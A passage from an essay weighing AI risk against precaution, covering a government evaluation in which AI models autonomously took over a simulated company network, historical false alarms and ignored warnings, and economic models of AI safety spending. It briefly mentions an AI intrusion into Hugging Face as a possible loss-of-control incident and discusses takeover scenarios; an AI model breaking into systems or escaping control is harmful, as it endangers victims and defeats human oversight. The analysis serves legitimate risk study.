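Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, suggest that the pressure will increase. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* points out that the institute had not planted a flaw for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run was $168. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April, when Claude Mythos Preview did.

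The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, the models' usual safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The low cost still matters. At $168 each, attempts on 100 companies would cost $16,800. If live defenders and other obstacles stopped 95 of them, the attacker would still get into five companies for about $3,400 each.

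This result also makes the NCSC's 2025 forecast look too mild. It called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely", which is now harder to defend, although a simulation without defenders doesn't prove that such attacks are practical. The agency seems to have changed its assessment. In November it warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* it wrote that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.

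### Who could have prevented the harm

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of what the autumn attacks cost, or of what basic protection would have cost the victims. Japan's figures count people and reports, not money. It is still possible to work out when protection is worth buying:

loss at which protection pays for itself = yearly cost of protection ÷ reduction in the yearly chance of a breach

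Suppose better security costs a company $20,000 a year and cuts its annual chance of a serious breach from 5% to 1%. The security pays for itself if a breach would cost more than $500,000. If AI doubles both chances, to 10% and 2%, that threshold falls to $250,000. A company that reasonably decided against the expense in 2024 could therefore be wrong to refuse the same protection in 2026.

Companies also tend to count only their own losses, so a company can decide against protection without holding any opinion about AI. Suppose a breach would cost the company $200,000 and its customers another $400,000. Even at the lower threshold, the company saves money by doing nothing, although the total loss of $600,000 is more than twice what would justify the protection.

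Most of the complacency was among organisations that had left old weaknesses unfixed. Horne said people had tolerated them "for far too long", and the agency's news release *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. These organisations had at least a year of public warnings. In Japan, security experts also blamed slow decisions inside organisations for letting the damage spread, according to News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses*.

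Not every victim was careless. The 2,200 companies affected by the attack on KARTE may have secured their own systems well and still lost data through a supplier. The people whose details leaked had no say in how much any company spent on security. Small organisations may also have lacked the staff to follow advice that a bank could follow easily.

The large companies that built their businesses on PHP without paying for its upkeep share responsibility for the October emergency. More funding in 2024 might have paid for a second review of the bugs, though reviewers might still have missed the danger. AI developers made attacks cheaper by publishing capable open models and failing to stop illegal resale. But defenders use open models too, and it isn't clear how many of these attacks tighter controls would have prevented.

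Governments were quicker to warn than to act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* that Japan's ruling party was speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space" by 12 October. At the end of the month the government was still preparing its emergency measures. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended strengthening society's defences. Starting then would have left about 17 months to prepare before the rise in September.

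The best-known sceptics deserve less of the blame. Marc Andreessen expected criminals to use AI and wanted defenders to use it too, and Gary Marcus complained that cybercrime got too little attention. There is no sign that companies neglected their security because they had been told superintelligence was far away. But the argument for waiting until harm is visible failed here. An organisation that followed it would have started work in September at the earliest, when attacks were already rising, and perhaps not until the NCSC confirmed the rise in late November.

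An organization that started preparing on the day of the Five Eyes alert in June would have had about three months. That is enough time to find forgotten keys and install overdue updates, which would probably have stopped many of the attacks the NCSC described. It is rarely enough to replace an outdated computer system, and many organizations decided to keep theirs years before anyone warned about AI agents.

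## False alarms and ignored warnings in other fields

The warnings about AI-assisted hacking came true within months, but many sceptics start from warnings that didn't. People have always feared new technology, they say, and the fears have always been wrong. algon33, in *the doomers were right*, sets out a typical version: Socrates thought books would weaken people's memories, others thought television would destroy reading, and the world thrived anyway. The same post notes that Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. In steps:

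1. People have warned about many new technologies.
2. Those warnings were wrong.
3. Warnings about AI are of the same kind.
4. So they are probably wrong too.

Learning from the track record of past warnings is reasonable, but applying it to AI requires a list of warnings that wasn't chosen to make a point, a count of how many came true, and a reason to put AI on that list rather than another.

The blogger Scott Alexander criticised this form of argument in 2024, after reading a thread about the coffee scare. He objected that one failed warning shows only that warnings can fail, which everyone already knew, and that anyone can reply with dangers people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. He then considered two ways to improve the argument. The first is to use the coffee story as a reminder that panics are usually baseless, but someone would have to show that baseless panics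 are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubted that anyone had. The second is to treat the story as one piece of evidence among many. That might work if someone had picked it at random from all past warnings, but a person who goes looking for a failed warning will always find one. Even if 180 out of 200 warnings had been right, a sceptic could fill a book with the other 20.

Alexander noticed the same weakness in an argument from his own side. Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of a way to produce one. The example shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't show that LeCun is wrong.

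The warning about coffee may have been right. Kings feared that people would plot revolutions in coffee houses, and people did. Machines also put textile workers out of work. Most people today remember these warnings as foolish because they are glad to have coffee and cheap cloth. That may be a fair judgement of the outcome, but the predicted harms still happened.

### Four false alarms out of 88

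*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 study by Hansen and Tickner, is the nearest thing to a proper list of alleged false alarms. It collects 88 cases in which critics had accused the authorities of overreacting to an environmental or health danger. The study appeared in the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a series from the European Environment Agency. The first volume, published in 2001, covered only ignored warnings. Its editors had invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

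Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later science showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is still undecided | 32 | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
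| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | The American swine flu programme of 1976 |

The other three false alarms were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American regulators' reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

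Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of works, several of them by critics of regulation, who had a strong incentive to choose the examples that best supported their case. Even so, almost a third of the dangers were real, including global warming and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. These real dangers are enough to refute the claim that such warnings are always wrong.

It doesn't follow that only 4 warnings in 88 are false. Scientists can rarely prove that something is harmless, so a baseless warning can remain "undecided" for decades. The MMR scare was baseless and led some British parents not to vaccinate their children, but Hansen and Tickner left it out because no government restricted the vaccine. The result depends heavily on the definition:

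| What counts as a false alarm | Cases | Share of the 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that meet Hansen and Tickner's definition | 4 | 5% |
| Those, plus alarms that regulators never acted on | 15 | 17% |
| Those, plus every undecided case | 47 | 53% |

The last figure is almost certainly too high, because some of the undecided dangers will turn out to be real. But 5% is probably too low. Some verdicts are also debatable. For example, Hansen and Tickner list the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe. They accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

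The publisher, the European Environment Agency, also had a point of view. Its *More or less precaution?*, another chapter of the 2013 volume, describes the opponents of precaution as vested interests and scientists who demand very strong evidence of harm. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, but their method can't show this. Their list contains only warnings that somebody had called false, and the editors of the series chose the ignored warnings separately. Nobody has drawn a fair sample of both, so neither side can say what share of past warnings came true.

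### Asbestos

Asbestos was cheap, strong and fireproof, and builders used it widely. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that its dust was injuring workers. In 1906 a French inspector described about 50 deaths among workers at one asbestos mill. In 1930 British government researchers reported scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers they had examined, and Britain introduced rules on factory dust the next year. The rules did little for people who handled asbestos elsewhere, such as builders and shipyard workers.

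In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving workers at a British asbestos factory had about ten times the usual rate of lung cancer. Five years later doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare and deadly cancer, even in people who had only lived near the mines. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999, 101 years after Deane's report.

Asbestos-related diseases still kill about 5,000 people a year in Britain, and the World Health Organization puts the worldwide toll at more than 200,000 a year. Most of these people inhaled the fibres decades ago. Because the cancers take so long to appear, a government that waits for the death rate to rise has already let another generation be exposed. According to a Dutch estimate from 1999, banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims.

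This is a warning against ignoring evidence because a product is useful and its makers are confident. It is less helpful for judging warnings about a loss of control over AI, because Deane could visit factories and see sick workers, whereas no AI takeover has yet happened for anyone to study. The case more closely resembles harms that have already begun on a small scale, such as AI-assisted fraud and hacking.

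### COVID-19 and the cost of a week

Each year of delay over asbestos added roughly one more year of exposure, but delay in an epidemic multiplies the harm. A scientist estimated in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that infections in mid-March 2020 were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days. At that rate, they grow 3.2- to 3.7-fold in a week.

The witness also described how caution about evidence could cause delays. On 11 February, one research group published its first estimate of how many infected people would die. The government's modelling advisers wanted comparable results from several independent groups, and did not report an agreed estimate until after 1 March. Checking a result is normally good practice, but if infections double every four days, they grow about 27-fold in the 19 days between those dates.

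The British government asked people to keep their distance on 16 March 2020 and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that this was "too little, too late", according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July.

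That number came from a model by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. The team simulated an earlier response and found 48% fewer deaths in the first wave, and the inquiry subtracted the simulated deaths from the actual ones. If an earlier response had simply moved the whole epidemic back by a week, the doubling times above would imply a larger fall of about 70%. One possible reason is that people had begun to avoid each other before the lockdown, which would already have slowed the spread.

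In February 2026 the head of Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation objected, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, to the inquiry's claim that modelling had "established" the reduction, since any model depends on assumptions. He had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The figure of 23,000 deaths therefore estimates the effect of moving both, not the legal order alone. The inquiry's secretary replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" had been too definitive, but that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence, not just one model.

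Other critics reject the estimate itself. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the inquiry of treating speculative modelling as historical fact. An article in UnHerd (2025) cites a review of many studies, which found that lockdowns reduced COVID deaths by just over 3% on average, and another study, which found that countries that acted earlier did not have fewer excess deaths.

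These results give good reason to doubt the exact figure, but they contradict it less directly than they seem to. A legal order may add little once most people are already staying at home, and a whole package of earlier measures could still save many lives. Countries are also hard to compare, since a government may act early because it expects a bad outbreak. The arithmetic of doubling doesn't depend on Ferguson's model, though it can't show how well any particular measure would have worked.

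People have also used the pandemic to argue against AI rules. In September, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) likened fears of extinction from AI to panic over Covid. In early October, JD Vance compared the furore over AI and the attempts to regulate it to the authorities' response to COVID-19, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19*, 2026).

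The comparison has some merit as a warning against overreaction. Many countries kept schools closed for long periods, and children fell behind. But one can believe that Britain acted too late in March 2020 and that some later restrictions went too far. The inquiry also found that the lockdown might have been shorter, or unnecessary, if the government had introduced milder measures sooner. If that is right, people who fear heavy-handed AI rules have a reason to support modest ones early.

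### When caution did the damage

The 1976 swine flu programme began with twelve sick soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, one of whom died after a forced march. They had a new strain of flu that resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Hansen and Tickner explain that the outbreak fitted several theories of the time, including one that major epidemics came every eleven years. Scientists also believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the entire country.

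About 40 million Americans had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then they had reports of 107 cases and six deaths, and the disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. The pandemic never came, and the government faced more than 4,100 lawsuits and paid $83 million in compensation.

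One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger became clearer. Officials reportedly thought that distributing it would then take too long. They had some evidence for this, because in 1957 flu had arrived early, when only about a quarter of the vaccine doses had reached patients. But storage would have avoided most of the harm, since stored vaccine can't make anyone ill. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew, but they criticise officials for not discussing the alternatives and the dissent openly.

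Germany's retreat from nuclear power is a counterexample to the suggestion that overregulation tends to do less lasting harm than neglect because people can correct it quickly. Germany permanently closed eight of its 17 reactors within months of the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, and the last three in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on power plants to estimate how the electricity system would have run without the closures. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. In a 2019 version of their paper, they estimated that the additional air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The version published in 2022 put the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from early deaths.

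At 1,100 deaths a year, the closures would save lives overall only if, without them, an accident killing 10,000 people would happen more than about once every nine years. No Western reactor has had an accident that deadly.

The estimate is uncertain because it relies on studies of how air pollution affects health rather than a count of individual victims. Nuclear power also produces long-lived waste, which is one reason Hansen and Tickner don't classify the fear of it as a false alarm. They add that American companies stopped ordering reactors largely because of the expense. That argument is weaker for Germany, where the reactors were already built and their main construction costs paid.

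Delay can therefore kill people, as Marc Andreessen claims. These deaths are easy to overlook because death certificates don't list reactor closures as a cause. But the closures did harm because people burned more coal instead, so the lesson for AI depends on what replaces a restricted system. For instance, people can keep using an old general-purpose model while a new one is being tested for safety.

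### The year 2000 problem

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900. By most estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

As with the PHP flaws, the lack of a Y2K disaster can't show whether the repairs worked or whether there had been little to repair. But the faults that programmers found beforehand, and the few they missed, show that the problem was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and the United States temporarily lost information from some of its spy satellites.

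Some countries and many small businesses did little to prepare for Y2K and had few serious failures, which suggests that part of the spending on preparation was unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect because those who didn't prepare often relied less on computers or used software that its makers had already fixed. Most likely, the danger was real and people overspent on it.

The ozone layer is an easier case to judge. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, and scientists could measure both the damage and the slow recovery. Critics still list it as a false alarm, even though anyone can check these measurements.

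OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 is unusually easy to judge because the company later released the full model and little misuse followed. Safeguards against AI-assisted biological weapons could be harder to judge. If nobody makes such a weapon by 2030, supporters will credit the safeguards and sceptics will say the danger was imaginary, and the absence of an attack will be consistent with both views. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording what models can do before developers add the safeguards.

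### Which list does AI belong on?

People who cite past panics to argue that fears about AI are unfounded still need a reason to group AI with false alarms, such as those about coffee, rather than with ignored warnings, such as those about asbestos. Warnings about AI concern several different dangers, so no single group fits them all.

AI-assisted hacking most resembles the early weeks of an epidemic. Attacks have already happened, people can count them, and reports of them have risen quickly. The lesson about delay applies as long as the growth continues. But attacks don't spread from victim to victim like a virus, and a few months of rapid growth may not last.

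A loss of control looks more like the events at Fort Dix. The intrusion into Hugging Face was a small incident that fitted an existing theory about what more capable systems would do, just as twelve sick soldiers fitted theories about flu. In 1976 that kind of fit misled most of the experts Ford consulted. The theory about AI may be better, and researchers have more than one incident to study, but the resemblance is a reason not to treat the intrusion as proof. The AI warning is also harder to settle than the swine flu forecast, which failed within a single winter, because a forecast of AI takeover without a date can remain open indefinitely.

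For extinction, a track record is no help at all, since nobody would be left to record a warning that had come true.

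## How to weigh a false alarm against a missed one

People have to decide how to act on a warning even without a track record to rely on, and they can be wrong in two ways. They can respond to a false alarm and waste resources on a precaution they didn't need, or miss a real one and lose whatever the precaution would have saved. One mistake can be much worse than the other, so the right decision depends on how bad each would be as well as how likely it is.

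Let C be the cost of a precaution and p the probability that the danger is real. A real danger causes a loss L, and the precaution prevents a share e of that loss. On average, the precaution pays when

p > C ÷ (e × L)

If C = 1, L = 200 and e = 0.1, the precaution prevents 20 units of loss when the danger is real, so it is worth taking when p is above 1/20, or 5%. These numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows how much each affects the threshold.

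| Case | C | L | e | The precaution pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 200 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Twice the cost | 2 | 200 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Five times the loss | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1% |
| A tenth of the loss | 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 50% |
| A more effective precaution | 1 | 200 | 0.5 | 1% |
| A nearly useless precaution | 1 | 200 | 0.01 | 50% |

Suppose p is 10%, so the danger is probably not real. A government that took the starting precaution in 100 such cases would spend 100, and about 90 of the alarms would be false. Without precautions, the other ten cases would cause losses of 2,000. The precautions would prevent a tenth of that, or 200, so the government would save more than it spent. Precautions can therefore be worthwhile even if AI is probably not dangerous and most past alarms were false. At p = 3%, though, the sceptic would be right to object, because the same precaution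 would cost more than it saves.

The size of the disaster matters just as much in real disputes. Suppose an outside audit of the kind SB 1047 required costs $5 million a year and cuts the chance of a disaster by a tenth. If the disaster is a $500 million cyberattack, the audit is worth its cost only if the yearly chance of such an attack is above 10%. If the disaster would do $200 billion of damage, the low end of what Dario Amodei feared from a botnet, the chance need only be above 0.025%.

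### What the simple calculation leaves out

Some precautions increase the danger. If careful developers slow down, a less careful one may take the lead. Suppose a precaution would normally reduce the expected loss by 10%, but there is a 30% chance that it lets a less careful developer lead and increases the loss by 10% instead. The average reduction then falls from 10% to 4%, and the threshold rises from 5% to 12.5%. If the chance is 50%, the precaution achieves nothing on average and is never worth taking. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists other ways a pause in AI development could backfire, such as pushing the work into military programmes or coming so early that people refuse to pause again when it would help.

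Delay also postpones benefits, and Marc Andreessen's claim that delay leads to deaths belongs in this part of the calculation. If a precaution costs 1 and postpones benefits worth 2, its full cost is 3 and the threshold triples from 5% to 15%.

Waiting can be the better choice when people will soon know more. Suppose p, the chance that the danger is real, is 3%, and a precaution that costs 1 would prevent a harm of 20. Taking the precaution immediately loses 0.4 on average compared with doing nothing. But suppose preparing it costs only 0.1, and a test next year will show whether the danger is real. People who prepare can then take the precaution only if they need it, which gains them 0.03 × (20 − 1) − 0.1 = 0.47 on average. *Radical Optionality* makes a related case for building governments' capacity to regulate AI now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. Preparing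 helps, however, only if the test result comes early enough to complete the precaution before the harm arrives.

Irreversible losses strengthen the case for caution, because people can't use what they learn later to undo them. Restrictions can be permanent too, as Germany's reactor closures were.

### Estimates of the probability

Several groups have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe. They answered differently worded questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

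| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or something similar | 5%, or 10% on one version of the question |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% |
| Specialists in the same tournament, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12% |
| Leading figures in work on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

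The researchers' figures come from a survey of more than 2,500 people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts defends the result in its *FAQ* by noting that four versions of the question got similar answers. Some researchers gave figures much higher than the median, which pulled the average above 10%. The 25% comes from 59 people about to attend a conference on existential risk, so it is a poor guide to expert opinion in general.

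The superforecasters' past record isn't enough to decide whom to believe. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had been resolved by mid-2025, and that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on them.

Experts and superforecasters agree more about smaller disasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, in the LEAP panel's May and June 2026 forecasts, both groups thought a major harm event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Such an event could fall far short of extinction, so this result is compatible with a low estimate of extinction risk.

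Sceptics are right that all these numbers are weakly grounded, since changing only the wording of a question doubled the researchers' median. But a poorly known probability isn't necessarily low. Someone who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should use the average, about 5%, in the formula.

Disagreement about p also matters less for some precautions than for others. If a precaution that prevents a tenth of the loss is worth taking only when p is above 5%, a superforecaster who accepts the 2.1% estimate would reject it and a specialist who accepts the 12% estimate would support it. If the same precaution prevented half the loss, the threshold would be 1%, and every group in the table would support it.

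### How much risk is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a fuller model of the choice between growth and safety in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but might kill everyone. How much risk people should accept depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption stops improving their lives.

In the simplest version, each year of using the AI carries a 1% chance of extinction. If every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, people should use the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer if they survived, but the total risk of extinction would be one in three. If the benefit of extra consumption levels off instead, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. At a yearly risk of 2%, they should not use the AI at all in either case, though Jones calls these yearly risks "completely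 made up".

In the second version, people face the risk only once, and AI may also improve medicine. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| How quickly extra consumption loses its value | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 57% |
| Quickly | 4.9% | 29% |
| Very quickly | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Better medicine makes such a difference because it adds years of life, which extinction would take away. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about building advanced AI if only one of them expects it to cure diseases. Jones's model didn't include the option of waiting while researchers made the AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *'The AI Dilemma'*, and after an August 2025 correction to the computer code, the results showed that a pause was worthwhile under some assumptions.

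### Adopting a technology while learning about it

Most businesses instead have to decide how soon to use a technology that already exists. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), models this decision for a technology that raises growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses.

In their example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, double a survey's median of about 10% for existential risk, to include lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to appear on average. Half of the industries that use the technology by then can't switch back, and the damage in each is between one and five times its output. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years.

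In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. The better technology spreads more slowly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. When the damage is small compared with the benefits, a technology that adds more to growth should instead be adopted faster.

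In this model, businesses left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. A tax on use could slow them down. Governments could also choose a more precise policy than a general pause and ban the technology only in the industries where it might do the most harm, until the danger looks small enough.

Acemoglu and Lensman assumed for simplicity that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology, and the 40- and 60-year figures depend on this assumption. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumed instead that regulators learn from real use. This generally favours faster adoption, because use reveals harms sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education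 as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory. Gans's reasoning suits harms like these, which people can survive and correct, but it can't justify learning about extinction by trial and error.

### Bostrom's case for taking the risk

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Everyone alive will die without a medical breakthrough, so refusing the operation isn't safe either. He considers only people who are alive now and gives them 40 more years on average. With superintelligence, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Building it immediately raises their life expectancy if

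(1 − chance of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any chance of extinction below 97%. That limit depends on an extraordinary medical advance. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while the technology becomes safer. Each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's wait, so waiting is worthwhile only while safety work removes at least roughly that much risk each year. If the chance of extinction starts at 20% and falls by a fifth every year, Bostrom's formula puts the best launch date a little over three years away, when the chance of extinction is still almost 10%. Across his models, the best delay is usually a few years or less. It is long mainly when the danger starts very high and safety improves slowly but steadily.

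He thinks a pause would help most once a superintelligent system is nearly ready, because researchers could then test the system itself. He advises moving quickly towards that point and being prepared to slow down before using the system widely. The decision to launch should depend on the test results rather than a date fixed in advance. He also says that the calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy.

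A gamble can raise average life expectancy even if it would probably kill everyone. At a 96% chance of extinction, for example, life expectancy would still rise from 40 years to 56. Few people would accept that gamble. Bostrom's later models allow for people who value an extra year less when they already expect a long life. This change favors more caution, but in most cases it doesn't lead to very long delays.

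In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, and by Bostrom's reasoning older people have more to gain from an early launch. But people also care about others, including people who haven't been born. Bostrom deliberately left future generations out, and he notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be best if future generations counted.

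### Tiny probabilities and future people

If future generations count, L could be enormous, because extinction could prevent so many lives. Critics worry that even a minuscule probability would then justify almost any precaution. With C = 1, e = 0.1 and L = 1 billion, a precaution is worth taking if the probability of the danger is more than one in 100 million, and almost any frightening story could meet that standard.

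Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward tomorrow. However little you trust the stranger, a large enough promise seems to make it rational to hand over the wallet. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists an interview in which the writer Tom Chivers called AI a plausible existential risk but said "it feels as if I'm in Pascal's mugging".

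This is a good objection to a calculation that works only if L is gigantic, but it is much weaker against probability estimates of several per cent, since people routinely insure their homes against less likely fires. If we count a baseless one-in-100-million chance that a precaution saves humanity, we should also count an equal chance that it destroys humanity. It is sensible to require some evidence that the danger is real and that the precaution reduces it.

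In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley agree that arguments based on future people, taken to their conclusion, would require people today to accept extreme sacrifices, and that a democratic government can't base its policy on that. But they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

Caring more about the future can justify accepting more risk. In one of Jones's examples, AI produces unlimited consumption, but extra consumption quickly loses its value. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable chance of extinction from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable chance from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

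### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much Americans should pay to protect themselves, without counting the benefits to future people. He starts from the value that US agencies place on a life, around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

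In his main example, Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction, arriving after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. In ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1%, though in a third of them it was zero. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the pandemic to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

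The 15.8% figure appears to be a mistake, at least in the paper's March 2025 version. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, based on Jones's figure of $85,000 for yearly GDP per person. It would reduce the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The formula seems to include ten years of risk reduction but only one year of cost. The simulations use the same formula, so their average is probably too high as well.

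The simple threshold gives a more modest answer from the same assumptions. Spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 a person and removes a quarter of the risk, so it is worthwhile if p is above 85,000 ÷ (0.25 × 10 million), or 3.4%. For small sums the threshold is about 2.5%, because the first dollars reduce risk the most. Very large spending could therefore make sense at the AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, but not at Jones's own 1%. His more cautious claim, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can often be justified, could still be right at a 1% risk if ten years of such spending removed more than 8.5% of that risk.

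Actual spending is far lower than any of these amounts. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post written with AI's help, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) puts 1% of US GDP at about $290 billion a year. Three OOMs, or orders of magnitude, is a factor of 1,000, so the title implies that actual spending is below $290 million. Even if the groups whose funding Nirit Weiss-Blatt traced had spent $1 billion on safety in a single year, that would have been about a third of 1% of the $290 billion.

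AI companies' own safety budgets are harder to see from outside. A generous guess is that OpenAI and Anthropic spend a tenth of their combined annualised revenue of $100 billion on safety. That would be $10 billion, or about 0.03% of US GDP.

Trained researchers are scarce and extra money can't produce them overnight, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone could usefully spend $290 billion a year on AI safety. A better test is how much a realistic increase would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. Suppose the United States spent an extra $1 billion a year for ten years. Valuing each life at $10 million puts the country's 340 million people at $3,400 trillion. If the chance of extinction is 1%, the money pays for itself if it removes 0.03% of that risk, lowering the chance from 1% to 0.9997%. A sceptic who puts the chance at 0.1% would need it to remove 0.3%. Nobody has measured what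 a billion dollars of safety work achieves, and some of it could even help companies build dangerous systems sooner. But expecting this much from an extra $1 billion a year takes far less optimism than believing that a sixth of national income would be well spent.
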